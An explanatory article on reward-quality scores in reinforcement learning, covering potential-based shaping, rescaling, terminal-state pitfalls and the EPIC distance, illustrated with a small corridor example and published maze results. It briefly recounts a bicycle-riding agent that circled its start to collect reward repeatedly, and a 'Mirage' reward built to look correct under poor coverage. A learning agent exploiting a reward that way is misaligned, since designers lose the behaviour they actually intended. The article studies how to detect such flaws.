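# Should a reward-quality score change when the reward is shaped or rescaled?

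## What is a reward-quality score, and when do two rewards count as the same?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. A reward function sets how much reward each step earns. Engineers write some reward functions by hand and fit others to human demonstrations or judgements, and they can make mistakes with either method. A reward-quality score measures how good a reward function is for a stated purpose.

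Two common changes to a reward, potential-based shaping and rescaling, leave the best behaviour unchanged but can alter how quickly an agent finds it. Whether a reward-quality score should change too depends on what the score is for, so one has to state its purpose.

### Rewards, returns and advantages

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') for taking action a in state s and arriving in s', and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

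Most of what follows uses one small example. A corridor has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal, G, where the episode ends. The action "forward" always takes the agent from A to B or from B to G, and "stay" always leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each successive reward multiplied by one more factor of γ. An agent that goes straight from A to the goal gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it first stays in A for one step, the discount factor reduces its return to 0.81.

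A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The V-value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average from that state. In the corridor, the optimal policy always moves forward, so V(A) = 0.9 and V(B) = 1. Staying once in A has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its advantage is −0.09. The advantage under an optimal policy is called the optimal advantage, and it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

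### Why score a reward without training on it?

The obvious way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, where a rollout is a recorded run of the trained policy. It takes a lot of compute because every candidate reward needs at least one separate training run. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, consider it too computationally demanding for large language models and for comparing large collections of rewards.

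A more serious problem is that the result depends on the learner's settings and luck as well as the quality of the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that a sound reward can look poor because the algorithm was brittle, the hyperparameters (settings a person fixes before training) were bad, or the training run was unlucky. Gleave and colleagues call such cases false negatives.

Rollouts can also give false positives. Suppose a user ranks three reachable states, and the reward under test swaps the second and third. The trained agent still goes to the user's favourite, so its rollouts look faultless. The error shows only if the favourite becomes unreachable, perhaps after deployment, and the agent goes to the state the user likes least.

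Gleave and colleagues also measured a case of this mixing. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it, in a simulated maze where a point mass has to get round a wall. The policy trained alongside one such reward had a mean true return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. When they trained new policies from scratch on the same reward, the mean true return was −27.3. The reward therefore looks nearly perfect if judged by the first policy and nearly useless if judged by the new ones. They interpret this to mean that the reward was reasonable on the transitions the first policy took but failed on the different ones a new learner tried.

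Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that designers who tune a reward by repeatedly training on it may over-engineer it for one algorithm or one configuration of the environment. They add that the rollout method evaluates a policy after training has finished, so it is poorly suited to applications where the agent's performance during learning also matters.

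These complaints are the case for a learner-independent surrogate, a reward-quality score that one computes without training an agent and uses in place of the agent's measured performance. Such a score needs another standard to compare the reward against, such as a reward already known to be right or a set of human preferences between runs. It also shares at least one weakness with the rollout method. Gleave and colleagues concede that any black-box test of a reward, including theirs, has predictive power only on the transitions it covers.

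The mixing argument applies when the aim is to judge the reward itself. The learner's settings are then noise, and leaving them out improves the score. But an engineer who wants to predict what will happen when a particular agent trains on a particular reward needs to account for the settings, because they affect the result.

### Shaping, rescaling and sameness

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, are the source of potential-based shaping. The designer picks a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds a term to the reward of every step:

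R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In practice the potential is usually a rough guess at how close a state is to the goal, so steps towards the goal tend to earn a little extra reward and steps away from it tend to lose some. Even if the guess is wrong, the optimal policies stay the same, because the added terms along any run cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. If episodes end, the potential of every terminal state must also be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states along with the formula.

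Some of the literature uses "shaping" more loosely, to mean any change to the reward. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes this usage but restricts the term to potential-based shaping. Even a sensible-looking bonus may change the optimal policy if it isn't potential-based.

Rescaling means multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every return by that number and keeps their order the same. The number must be positive because a negative one would reverse the order and zero would make all returns equal.

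A score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to the reward never changes the score. An equivalence class is then a set of rewards that one can turn into one another by the transformations the score ignores. Gleave and colleagues write down the class for shaping and rescaling together. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent when there are a number λ > 0 and a potential Φ such that, for every possible step,

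R₂(s, a, s') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Rewards that are equivalent in this sense have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities and starting distribution, as long as the states, actions and discount factor are the same. This is a much stronger requirement than having the same optimal policies in a single environment. The reward with the user's second and third choices swapped meets the weaker requirement as long as the favourite state remains reachable, but it doesn't meet the stronger one.

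Sharing an optimal policy may not be enough for two rewards to count as the same. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from never leaving the start, though most people would care about the difference. The paper therefore allows a task to be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, or an ordering over trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Shaping and rescaling by a positive factor both preserve the ordering over policies, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) observes, and that paper treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent for this reason.

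### Specification and guidance

So far, two rewards have counted as the same when they imply the same thing about what the agent ought to do. But a reward is also used to help the agent learn. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, observes that standard practice uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to steer its learning, and argues that the two uses can call for different functions. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these roles evaluation and guidance. Abel and colleagues, who take the distinction from Sorg, contrast the reward that defines the task with the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it.

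When scoring a reward, it is useful to distinguish its specification from its guidance. A reward's specification is how it ranks behaviours. Its guidance is how much it helps a particular learner find the behaviour it specifies. Sorg gives the example of a chess program. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing specify the aim well enough, but they come only once a game, so a learner gets little guidance from them. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen gives more frequent feedback, although capturing queens is not the aim.

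The chess example also carries a risk, since a large enough bonus for queens might teach the program to prefer queens to wins. One of Sorg's experiments shows how much the best rewards for the two roles can differ. In a simulated 6 × 6 grid, an agent could eat worms, which was easy to learn, or carry a worm past some barriers and exchange it for a fish, which was harder. The designer's reward was 0.04 for a worm and 1 for a fish. Sorg then searched for the reward, defined on the agent's level of hunger, that would lead a simple learning agent to earn the most for the designer within a fixed number of steps. With limits of up to 25,000 steps, agents using the best rewards found got almost all of the designer's return from worms, and with limits of 26,000 or more they got almost all of it from fish. At every limit, these agents beat the agent that learned from the designer's own reward, even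 after Sorg had added the most favourable constant to that reward.

This is one small environment built to make a point, and Sorg did not limit the search to shaped versions of the designer's reward. Still, it is evidence that guidance is not always a harmless addition to a correct specification. When the agent has little time to learn, the best reward to train on may direct it to something the designer values less.

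How well a reward guides learning also depends on the learner. According to Bratman and colleagues, an agent with no limits relative to its environment gains nothing from a separate guiding reward. For agents that do have limits, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of shaping varies with the learner's initial Q-values and the rewards the task already supplies. Scoring guidance therefore requires specifying a learner, or at least assuming one, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a score that doesn't depend on the learner.

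The disagreement over shaping follows from this. It seems that a score meant to measure specification must ignore shaping. Muslimani and colleagues argue that a score that changes under shaping or rescaling is unreliable because it rates functionally equivalent rewards differently. Wang and colleagues include a shaped copy of the true reward in their tests as a case that should score about the same as the original. But designers mostly shape a reward to speed up learning, so a score meant to measure guidance seems to need to register shaping. If it treats all shaped versions alike, it can't distinguish a potential that halves the training time from one that doubles it.

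### Four candidate rewards

The corridor is small enough to check both demands by hand. Only the reward varies between the four candidates, while the states, actions and discount factor stay fixed. Candidate 1 is the sparse reward, which is 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise. Candidates 2 and 3 add shaping to the sparse reward. Candidate 2 uses Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1, and Candidate 3 uses Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 0. Both set Φ(G) = 0, as the rule for terminal states requires. Candidate 4 is the sparse reward plus 0.2 for every stay in A.

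| Candidate | Forward from A | Stay in A | Forward from B | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Shaped, Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3. Shaped, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Sparse plus 0.2 per stay in A | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Each shaped entry comes from the formula. Under candidate 2, for example, moving forward from B earns the original 1, plus 0.9 × 0 for arriving in G, minus 1 for leaving B, for a total of 0. Staying in A earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09.

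No potential can produce candidate 4, even though it changes only one entry. A shaping term of 0.2 for staying in A requires 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0.2, so Φ(A) = −2. Moving forward from A must gain nothing, so 0.9Φ(B) + 2 = 0 and Φ(B) is about −2.22. Staying in B would then have to earn about 0.22, but under candidate 4 it earns 0. The bonus is shaping only in the loose sense, and Ng and colleagues identified bonuses of this kind as the cause of some well-known "bugs" in earlier attempts to speed up learning.

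## What do shaping and rescaling preserve, and what do they change?

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best behaviour because almost all of the added terms cancel over a run. This guarantee can fail, mostly because of the terms at the end of an episode.

### How the shaping terms cancel

Consider a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the reward of the first step, γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) to the reward of the second, and so on. The return multiplies each successive reward by one more factor of γ, so over three steps shaping contributes

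(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂))

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, shaping has added

γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

to the return. If the run goes on for ever, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded (it never exceeds some fixed size). If the run ends in a terminal state, the term is zero because the potential there is zero. In both cases, shaping lowers the return of the whole run by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does along the way.

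Candidate 3 has Φ(A) = 1, so every return from A should fall by 1. Going straight to the goal earns 0.9 under the sparse reward and −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 under candidate 3. Staying in A once before going earns 0.81 under the sparse reward and −0.1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.19 under candidate 3. Both returns fall by 1, so going straight to the goal is still better by 0.09.

Earlier forms of shaping lacked this cancellation. Ng and colleagues were responding to cases such as an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could earn the reward again on every lap. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. It may still give a positive reward for individual steps of a loop, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A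 Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but the agent can't raise its total by looping.

In the corridor, a potential of −2 in A and 0 elsewhere adds 0.2 for every stay in A, the same bonus as in candidate 4. An agent that stays for ever collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which comes to 2. But the potential also adds 2 for moving from A to B, so an agent that leaves at once gets the same total and can still collect the reward at the goal. Candidate 4 adds the bonus for staying but not the 2 for leaving, so staying in A for ever is worth 2, while going to the goal is worth only 0.9.

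### Values and advantages

V-values and Q-values are expected returns, so shaping lowers them in the same way. For any policy and any state s,

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where V' and Q' are the values under the shaped reward. The two fall by the same amount because both describe runs that start in s. Their difference, the advantage, therefore stays exactly as it was. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this for every policy, not only the optimal one. Take an agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stay or move forward. Moving forward from A has an advantage of about 0.074 for this agent under each of the first three candidates.

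Ng and colleagues reached the result for the optimal policy another way. The Bellman equation sets an action's optimal Q-value equal to its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Since the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, Q − Φ is the optimal Q-value of the shaped problem.

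The optimal values and advantages of the four candidates are as follows.

| Candidate | V(A) | V(B) | Advantage: forward from A | Stay in A | Forward from B | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2. Shaped, Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3. Shaped, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4. Sparse plus 0.2 per stay in A | 2 | 1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

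The first three candidates have identical advantages although their rewards and values differ. Candidate 4 reverses the choice in A.

Candidate 2's immediate rewards (0, −0.09, 0 and −0.1) equal its advantages. Its potential in each state is that state's optimal V-value under the sparse reward, so shaping makes every optimal V-value zero. With those at zero, an action's immediate reward is enough to determine how good the action is. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating this potential for that reason, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* notes that computing it exactly requires the solution the agent is trying to learn.

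The result for values implies that shaping also preserves the ranking of policies. A policy's expected return is its V-value averaged over the starting states, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of those states. The gap in expected return between any two policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that was within 0.01 of the best before shaping is still within 0.01 afterward.

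The comparison has to use the same distribution of starting states for both policies. Suppose the potential is 0 in A and 1 in B. A run straight to the goal still earns 0.9 if it starts in A, but the return of a run from B falls from 1 to 0. The run from B was the better of the two, but shaping makes it look much worse. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, since the agent can't choose where it starts, but it can change how individual runs from different starting states rank.

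### What the 1999 theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward preserves the optimal policies, because of the cancellation. They also proved that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve them for all transition probabilities and all original rewards.

Bahrpeyma warns that people sometimes misread the second direction as a claim that every useful bonus must be potential-based. A bonus of another form may be safe in a particular task. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 0.05 for each stay in A, instead of candidate 4's 0.2. No potential can produce this bonus either, but staying in A forever is now worth 0.5, which is less than the 0.9 for going to the goal, so the optimal policy does not change.

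The optimal policy stays the same only because of the details of this corridor. If the reward at the goal were 0.5 instead of 1, going there from A would be worth 0.45, and staying would be better. Changing the transitions could have the same effect. If moving forward from B reached the goal only one time in ten and otherwise left the agent in B, going for the goal would be worth about 0.47 from A, so the agent should again stay and collect 0.5. Shaping would have preserved the optimal policy in all of these cases.

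Why does no other form work everywhere? Suppose an added term F contributes the same total to every run from a given state, and write that total as −Φ(s). The total consists of the term for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state on:

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s')

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping. So if F is not potential-based, it must give different totals to two runs from the same state. We could then choose an original reward under which the run with the lower total from F is slightly better, and adding F would reverse the order.

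The last step of this argument works only if the agent can choose between the two runs. The 1999 proof ensured this by assuming that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, object that designers usually know more. In a grid world, they may be unsure where the walls are but know that the agent can't teleport across the grid. Such knowledge rules out many environments, and a term that was unsafe only in those might become acceptable.

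Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing something about the environment mostly doesn't give the designer more options. Shaping with a bounded potential is still the only safe addition as long as, whenever a state has two possible next states, the designer can't rule out that different actions lead to them. This makes the theorem much more relevant to real tasks. A designer who wants a guarantee that covers all original rewards has little alternative to shaping, even with a fairly good idea of how the environment works. A designer who cares about a single known task has more freedom, but has to check that the bonus is safe there.

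### What rescaling does

Multiplying every reward by a positive c multiplies the returns, V-values, Q-values and advantages by c and keeps the ordering of policies the same. For example, multiplying the sparse reward by 10 gives V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10, and the advantages become 0, −0.9, 0 and −1. The ordering is preserved for agents that maximize only expected return, but the scale can matter if the objective also rewards randomness.

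A score built from raw advantages therefore ignores shaping but not scale. For example, a score could measure how far a candidate's optimal advantages are from those of the sparse reward. Candidates 2 and 3 would match exactly. The sparse reward multiplied by 10 would be off by 0.81 for staying in A and by 0.9 for staying in B, although it ranks all policies in the same order. The score needs a separate step to remove scale.

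### Which quantities ignore which changes?

Skalse and colleagues catalogue the changes to a reward that leave various quantities unchanged. Besides shaping and rescaling, they consider redistribution over next states, which changes the reward for each possible outcome of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same. For example, suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the reward is 1 in either case. Rewards of 101 for X and −99 for Y would also give an expected reward of 1.

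| Quantity | Shaping with potential Φ | Redistribution over next states | Rescaling by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | Changes | Changes | × c |
| Q-values | Fall by Φ(s) | Same | × c |
| Advantages | Same | Same | × c |
| Return of a complete run | Falls by Φ(s₀) | Changes | × c |
| Ordering of policies | Same | Same | Same |
| Optimal policies | Same | Same | Same |

In a given environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of the three changes in the table turns one into the other. This requires that the agent can reach every state, since rewards in an unreachable state can't affect any policy's return. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states this result and credits the proof to Skalse and Abate (2023).

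Many more changes preserve the optimal policies. The states can take any new values, and each wrong action can be worse than the best one by any amount, as long as the best actions remain the best. In the corridor, a reward of 0 for moving forward, −5 for staying in A and −0.001 for staying in B has the same optimal policy as the sparse reward. But starting from A, a policy that never leaves A and one that moves to B and stays there both earn 0 under the sparse reward. Under the new reward, the first earns −50 and the second about −0.009.

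This reward would count as a perfect substitute under a score based only on optimal policies. That is reasonable if the agent is sure to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues observe that practical learning algorithms often don't guarantee this, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. The ordering also ranks imperfect policies against each other, so it matters whenever training ends before the agent finds an optimal one.

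Redistribution is safe only as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. In the example with X and Y, suppose the probability of reaching X rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The original reward still has an expected value of 1, but the redistributed one now has an expected value of 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever two environments have different transition probabilities, one can redistribute a reward so that it keeps its expected value in the first environment and has any chosen expected value in the second.

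*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* notes that shaping, unlike redistribution, preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues therefore leave redistribution out of their equivalence class, which has to hold for any transition probabilities. Someone who will use a reward in only one environment can safely choose a score that ignores shaping, rescaling and redistribution, but someone who might move the reward to another environment needs a score that changes when the reward is redistributed.

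### What happens at the end of an episode

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^TΦ(s_T) at the end of a run. If this term isn't zero, it can depend on the final state, which the agent may be able to choose.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. From a state with a potential of zero, one action ends the episode at a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another ends it at a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second goal, but shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore chooses the wrong goal whenever γ is greater than 10/99 (about 0.1), as almost every discount factor used in practice is.

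Shaping can also change the best policy when there is only one goal, if the agent can avoid reaching it. If G has a potential of −2 in the corridor, and A and B have a potential of 0, then moving from B into the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Staying in B earns 0, so the agent's best policy is never to reach the goal.

In theory, one could treat a terminal state as a state that the agent can never leave and keep applying the shaping formula there. Each further step would add γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T), and the discounted sum of these terms over infinitely many steps would be −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential. Real training programs end the run when the agent reaches the terminal state, so the agent never receives these rewards.

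Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the step into the goal. He now rejects this because the states just before the goals could also differ in potential, which would distort the choice in the same way. He instead sets the potential itself to zero wherever a run stops. Bahrpeyma gives a more general requirement, that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and treats zero potential as the usual way to meet it.

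"Wherever a run stops" includes time limits. Many training programs cut a run off after a fixed number of steps, and the state where this happens then counts as terminal in the sum. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that stays in A throughout and one that moves to B and stays there both earn 0 under the sparse reward. Under candidate 3, the first earns about −0.65 and the second −1. The difference of 0.35 is 0.9¹⁰ × Φ(A), the term left in the sum when the run is cut off in A.

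With a discount factor of 0.9, this residue shrinks to a negligible 0.005 or so after 50 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is still about 0.6. The problem is worst for short runs and for agents that weight the future heavily. Skalse and colleagues find that any kind of shaping changes the return of a fragment of a run, which matters for a score that relies on short clips.

Grześ's remedy also works for time limits. The program sets the potential to zero for the state where a run stops, and the same state can keep its normal potential in runs that continue. But the shaping term then depends on whether a step is the last one, which can't be determined from s, a and s' alone. A table of rewards for individual steps therefore doesn't show whether the designer took this precaution, and a score that receives only the table can't account for it.

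Without discounting (γ = 1), the residue doesn't shrink, however long the run is. For this case, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state with zero potential and no further rewards. The corridor doesn't meet this assumption, because an agent can stay in A or B forever.

### Two more ways to lose the cancellation

The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose a designer forgets the γ and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) while the agent still discounts by 0.9. With candidate 2's potential, the agent earns 1 − 1 = 0 for moving from B to the goal and 0 for staying in B. Finishing is then no better than staying, and if Φ(B) were slightly larger than 1, staying would be better. The mistake adds an unintended bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s') to proper shaping for each arrival in a state, which the agent can collect repeatedly.

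The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, but some methods revise the potential during training as they learn more about the task. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved the guarantee still holds if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. Each step then subtracts the same number that the previous step added, apart from the discount, so the sum still telescopes. The cancellation fails if a program stores old transitions and later updates only the new state's potential.

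### Why adding a constant can change the best policy

In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward is as harmless as rescaling. Adding k to the reward at every step raises every return by k/(1 − γ), and a constant potential of −k/(1 − γ) would have the same effect. Bahrpeyma therefore allows for rescaling and added constants when restating the 1999 theorem for such tasks.

In an episodic task, the agent can influence how many steps it takes, and therefore how often it collects the constant. If we add 0.2 to the sparse reward at every step in the corridor, moving from B into the goal is worth 1.2, but staying in B forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent should now avoid the goal. Any constant above 1/9 has this effect from B.

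A constant potential can't produce this reward because the potential of G has to be zero. With a potential of −2 in A and B and 0 in G, shaping adds 0.2 to every step within the corridor but 2 to the step into the goal. Finishing from B is then worth 3 and staying is worth 2, so finishing is better by 1, as it was under the sparse reward. The plain constant adds only 0.2 to the final step, and the missing 1.8 makes staying better.

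It is always safe to add a constant to the return of every run from a given state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping: the returns of all runs from s rise by k exactly when the shaping potential at s is −k. A score for episodic tasks therefore shouldn't be invariant to constants in the reward just because it is invariant to shaping. If it were, it would give the same rating to the sparse reward and to the version with 0.2 added, even though only the sparse reward makes finishing worthwhile.

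Adding a negative constant can cause the opposite problem. Designers often subtract a small penalty at each step to make an agent hurry, and this does no harm in the corridor because the goal is the only way out. But suppose A also had an exit that ended the episode with a reward of 0. If the penalty were more than 1 per step, even the step into the goal would have a negative net reward, and the agent's best policy from A would be to leave by the exit at once.

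## How can a score be built to ignore shaping and scale?

Scoring a candidate reward by comparing its numbers directly with those of a reference reward that the designer trusts gives the wrong answer in the corridor. With the sparse reward as the reference, the score can be the Euclidean distance between rows of the candidate table (the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column). Candidate 2, which differs from the reference only by shaping, is about 1.01 away, while candidate 4 is only 0.2 away even though its best policy is to stay in A forever.

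Scale causes a similar problem. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that a very small reward and its negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

The usual method, which EPIC, DARD and STARC all follow, has three steps. It first replaces each reward with a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping because the potential cancels. It then removes the scale, for example by dividing each canonical form by its size, and finally measures the distance between the results. EPIC, DARD and STARC differ mainly in how they compute the canonical form, and therefore in what information about the environment they require.

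All three need a reference reward, which benchmarks often supply but most real tasks don't. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in.

### EPIC

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the method that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its canonical form is

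C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', U, S') − R(s, U, S') − γR(S, U, S')]

E is the average over the random variables, which are written as capital letters. S and S' are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and U is a random action. The formula corrects a step's reward using the average rewards for leaving s', leaving s, and leaving a random state.

To see why the potential cancels, suppose shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to every reward, and let m be the average potential of a random state. Each term in the canonical form then changes as follows.

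| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s', U, S')] | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, U, S')] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −E[γR(S, U, S')] | γm − γ²m |

The right-hand column adds up to zero for any choice of the two distributions, so a reward and its shaped copy have the same canonical form.

EPIC then compares the canonical forms on transitions from a coverage distribution, which the user chooses. It computes their Pearson correlation ρ, which doesn't change if one multiplies either reward by a positive number, and turns it into a distance:

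D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the canonical form and the correlation use the same distributions, this distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two canonical forms after dividing each by its length. EPIC therefore fits the three-step recipe exactly.

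Pearson correlation also ignores added constants. Gleave and colleagues assume a task that never ends, where this does no harm. In the episodic corridor, however, the EPIC distance would be zero between the sparse reward and a version with 0.2 added on every transition, including imaginary ones out of the goal. For EPIC to detect the difference, the user has to treat G as a state the agent never leaves, keep its reward at zero, and include it in the coverage distribution.

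### What EPIC guarantees and how it performed

Regret is the return, measured by the reference reward, that an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the candidate's optimal policy instead of the reference's, its regret is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the reference reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution fits. The probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition must not, at any time, exceed K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives that transition. The theorem holds in any environment that meets this condition, including untested ones.

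The bound is loose. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. This is 18 in the corridor if we count G as a state, so the bound multiplies the reward's size and the distance by 16 × 18 × 10 = 2,880, even though no policy in the corridor can lose a return of more than 1. The theorem shows that regret must vanish as the distance goes to zero, but a user can infer almost nothing about the actual loss from a moderate distance.

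There is no matching lower bound, so a large distance needn't mean a large loss. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance could provide one for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and the reward depends only on the states, all policies have the same expected return and regret is always zero.

One of their small tests shows why they wanted a distance that holds across environments. It compares two rewards, Path and Cliff, in a 3 × 3 grid. The two have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, however, the best policy under Cliff takes a longer route, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4. EPIC puts the two rewards 0.27 apart, whereas rollouts in the grid without slipping would look the same.

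The main experiment used the maze in which a point mass has to get round a wall. Gleave and colleagues fitted four rewards to data from the known true reward, using regression on reward labels, comparisons between trajectories, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. They measured the EPIC distance of each reward from the true one with three coverage distributions. They then trained agents on each reward from nine random seeds, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

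| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
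| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distance separates the good rewards from the bad among the four fitted rewards, and the ranking is the same for all three coverage distributions. It is less clear that EPIC can rank good rewards against each other. The reward from trajectory comparisons is always further from the true reward than the one from regression, but it produced better agents when the wall moved. The sample is also small, with only four rewards in one maze.

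Mirage shows how poor coverage can make a score misleading. A random policy rarely reaches the spot behind the wall and an expert almost never does, so on data from either one, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the fitted rewards do. Yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst fitted reward. Only the mixture, which switches between the expert and random actions, gets round the wall and then wanders far enough to reveal the flaw in Mirage.

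Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler methods. One searches the candidate's equivalence class for the reward closest to the reference, and the other correlates the returns of whole episodes. On a task where an agent moves along a line towards the origin, EPIC put pairs of equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart. The search put one such pair 0.58 apart because it didn't find the closest reward. Correlating returns put the same pair 0.56 apart because the episodes began in different places, so shaping lowered their returns by different amounts.

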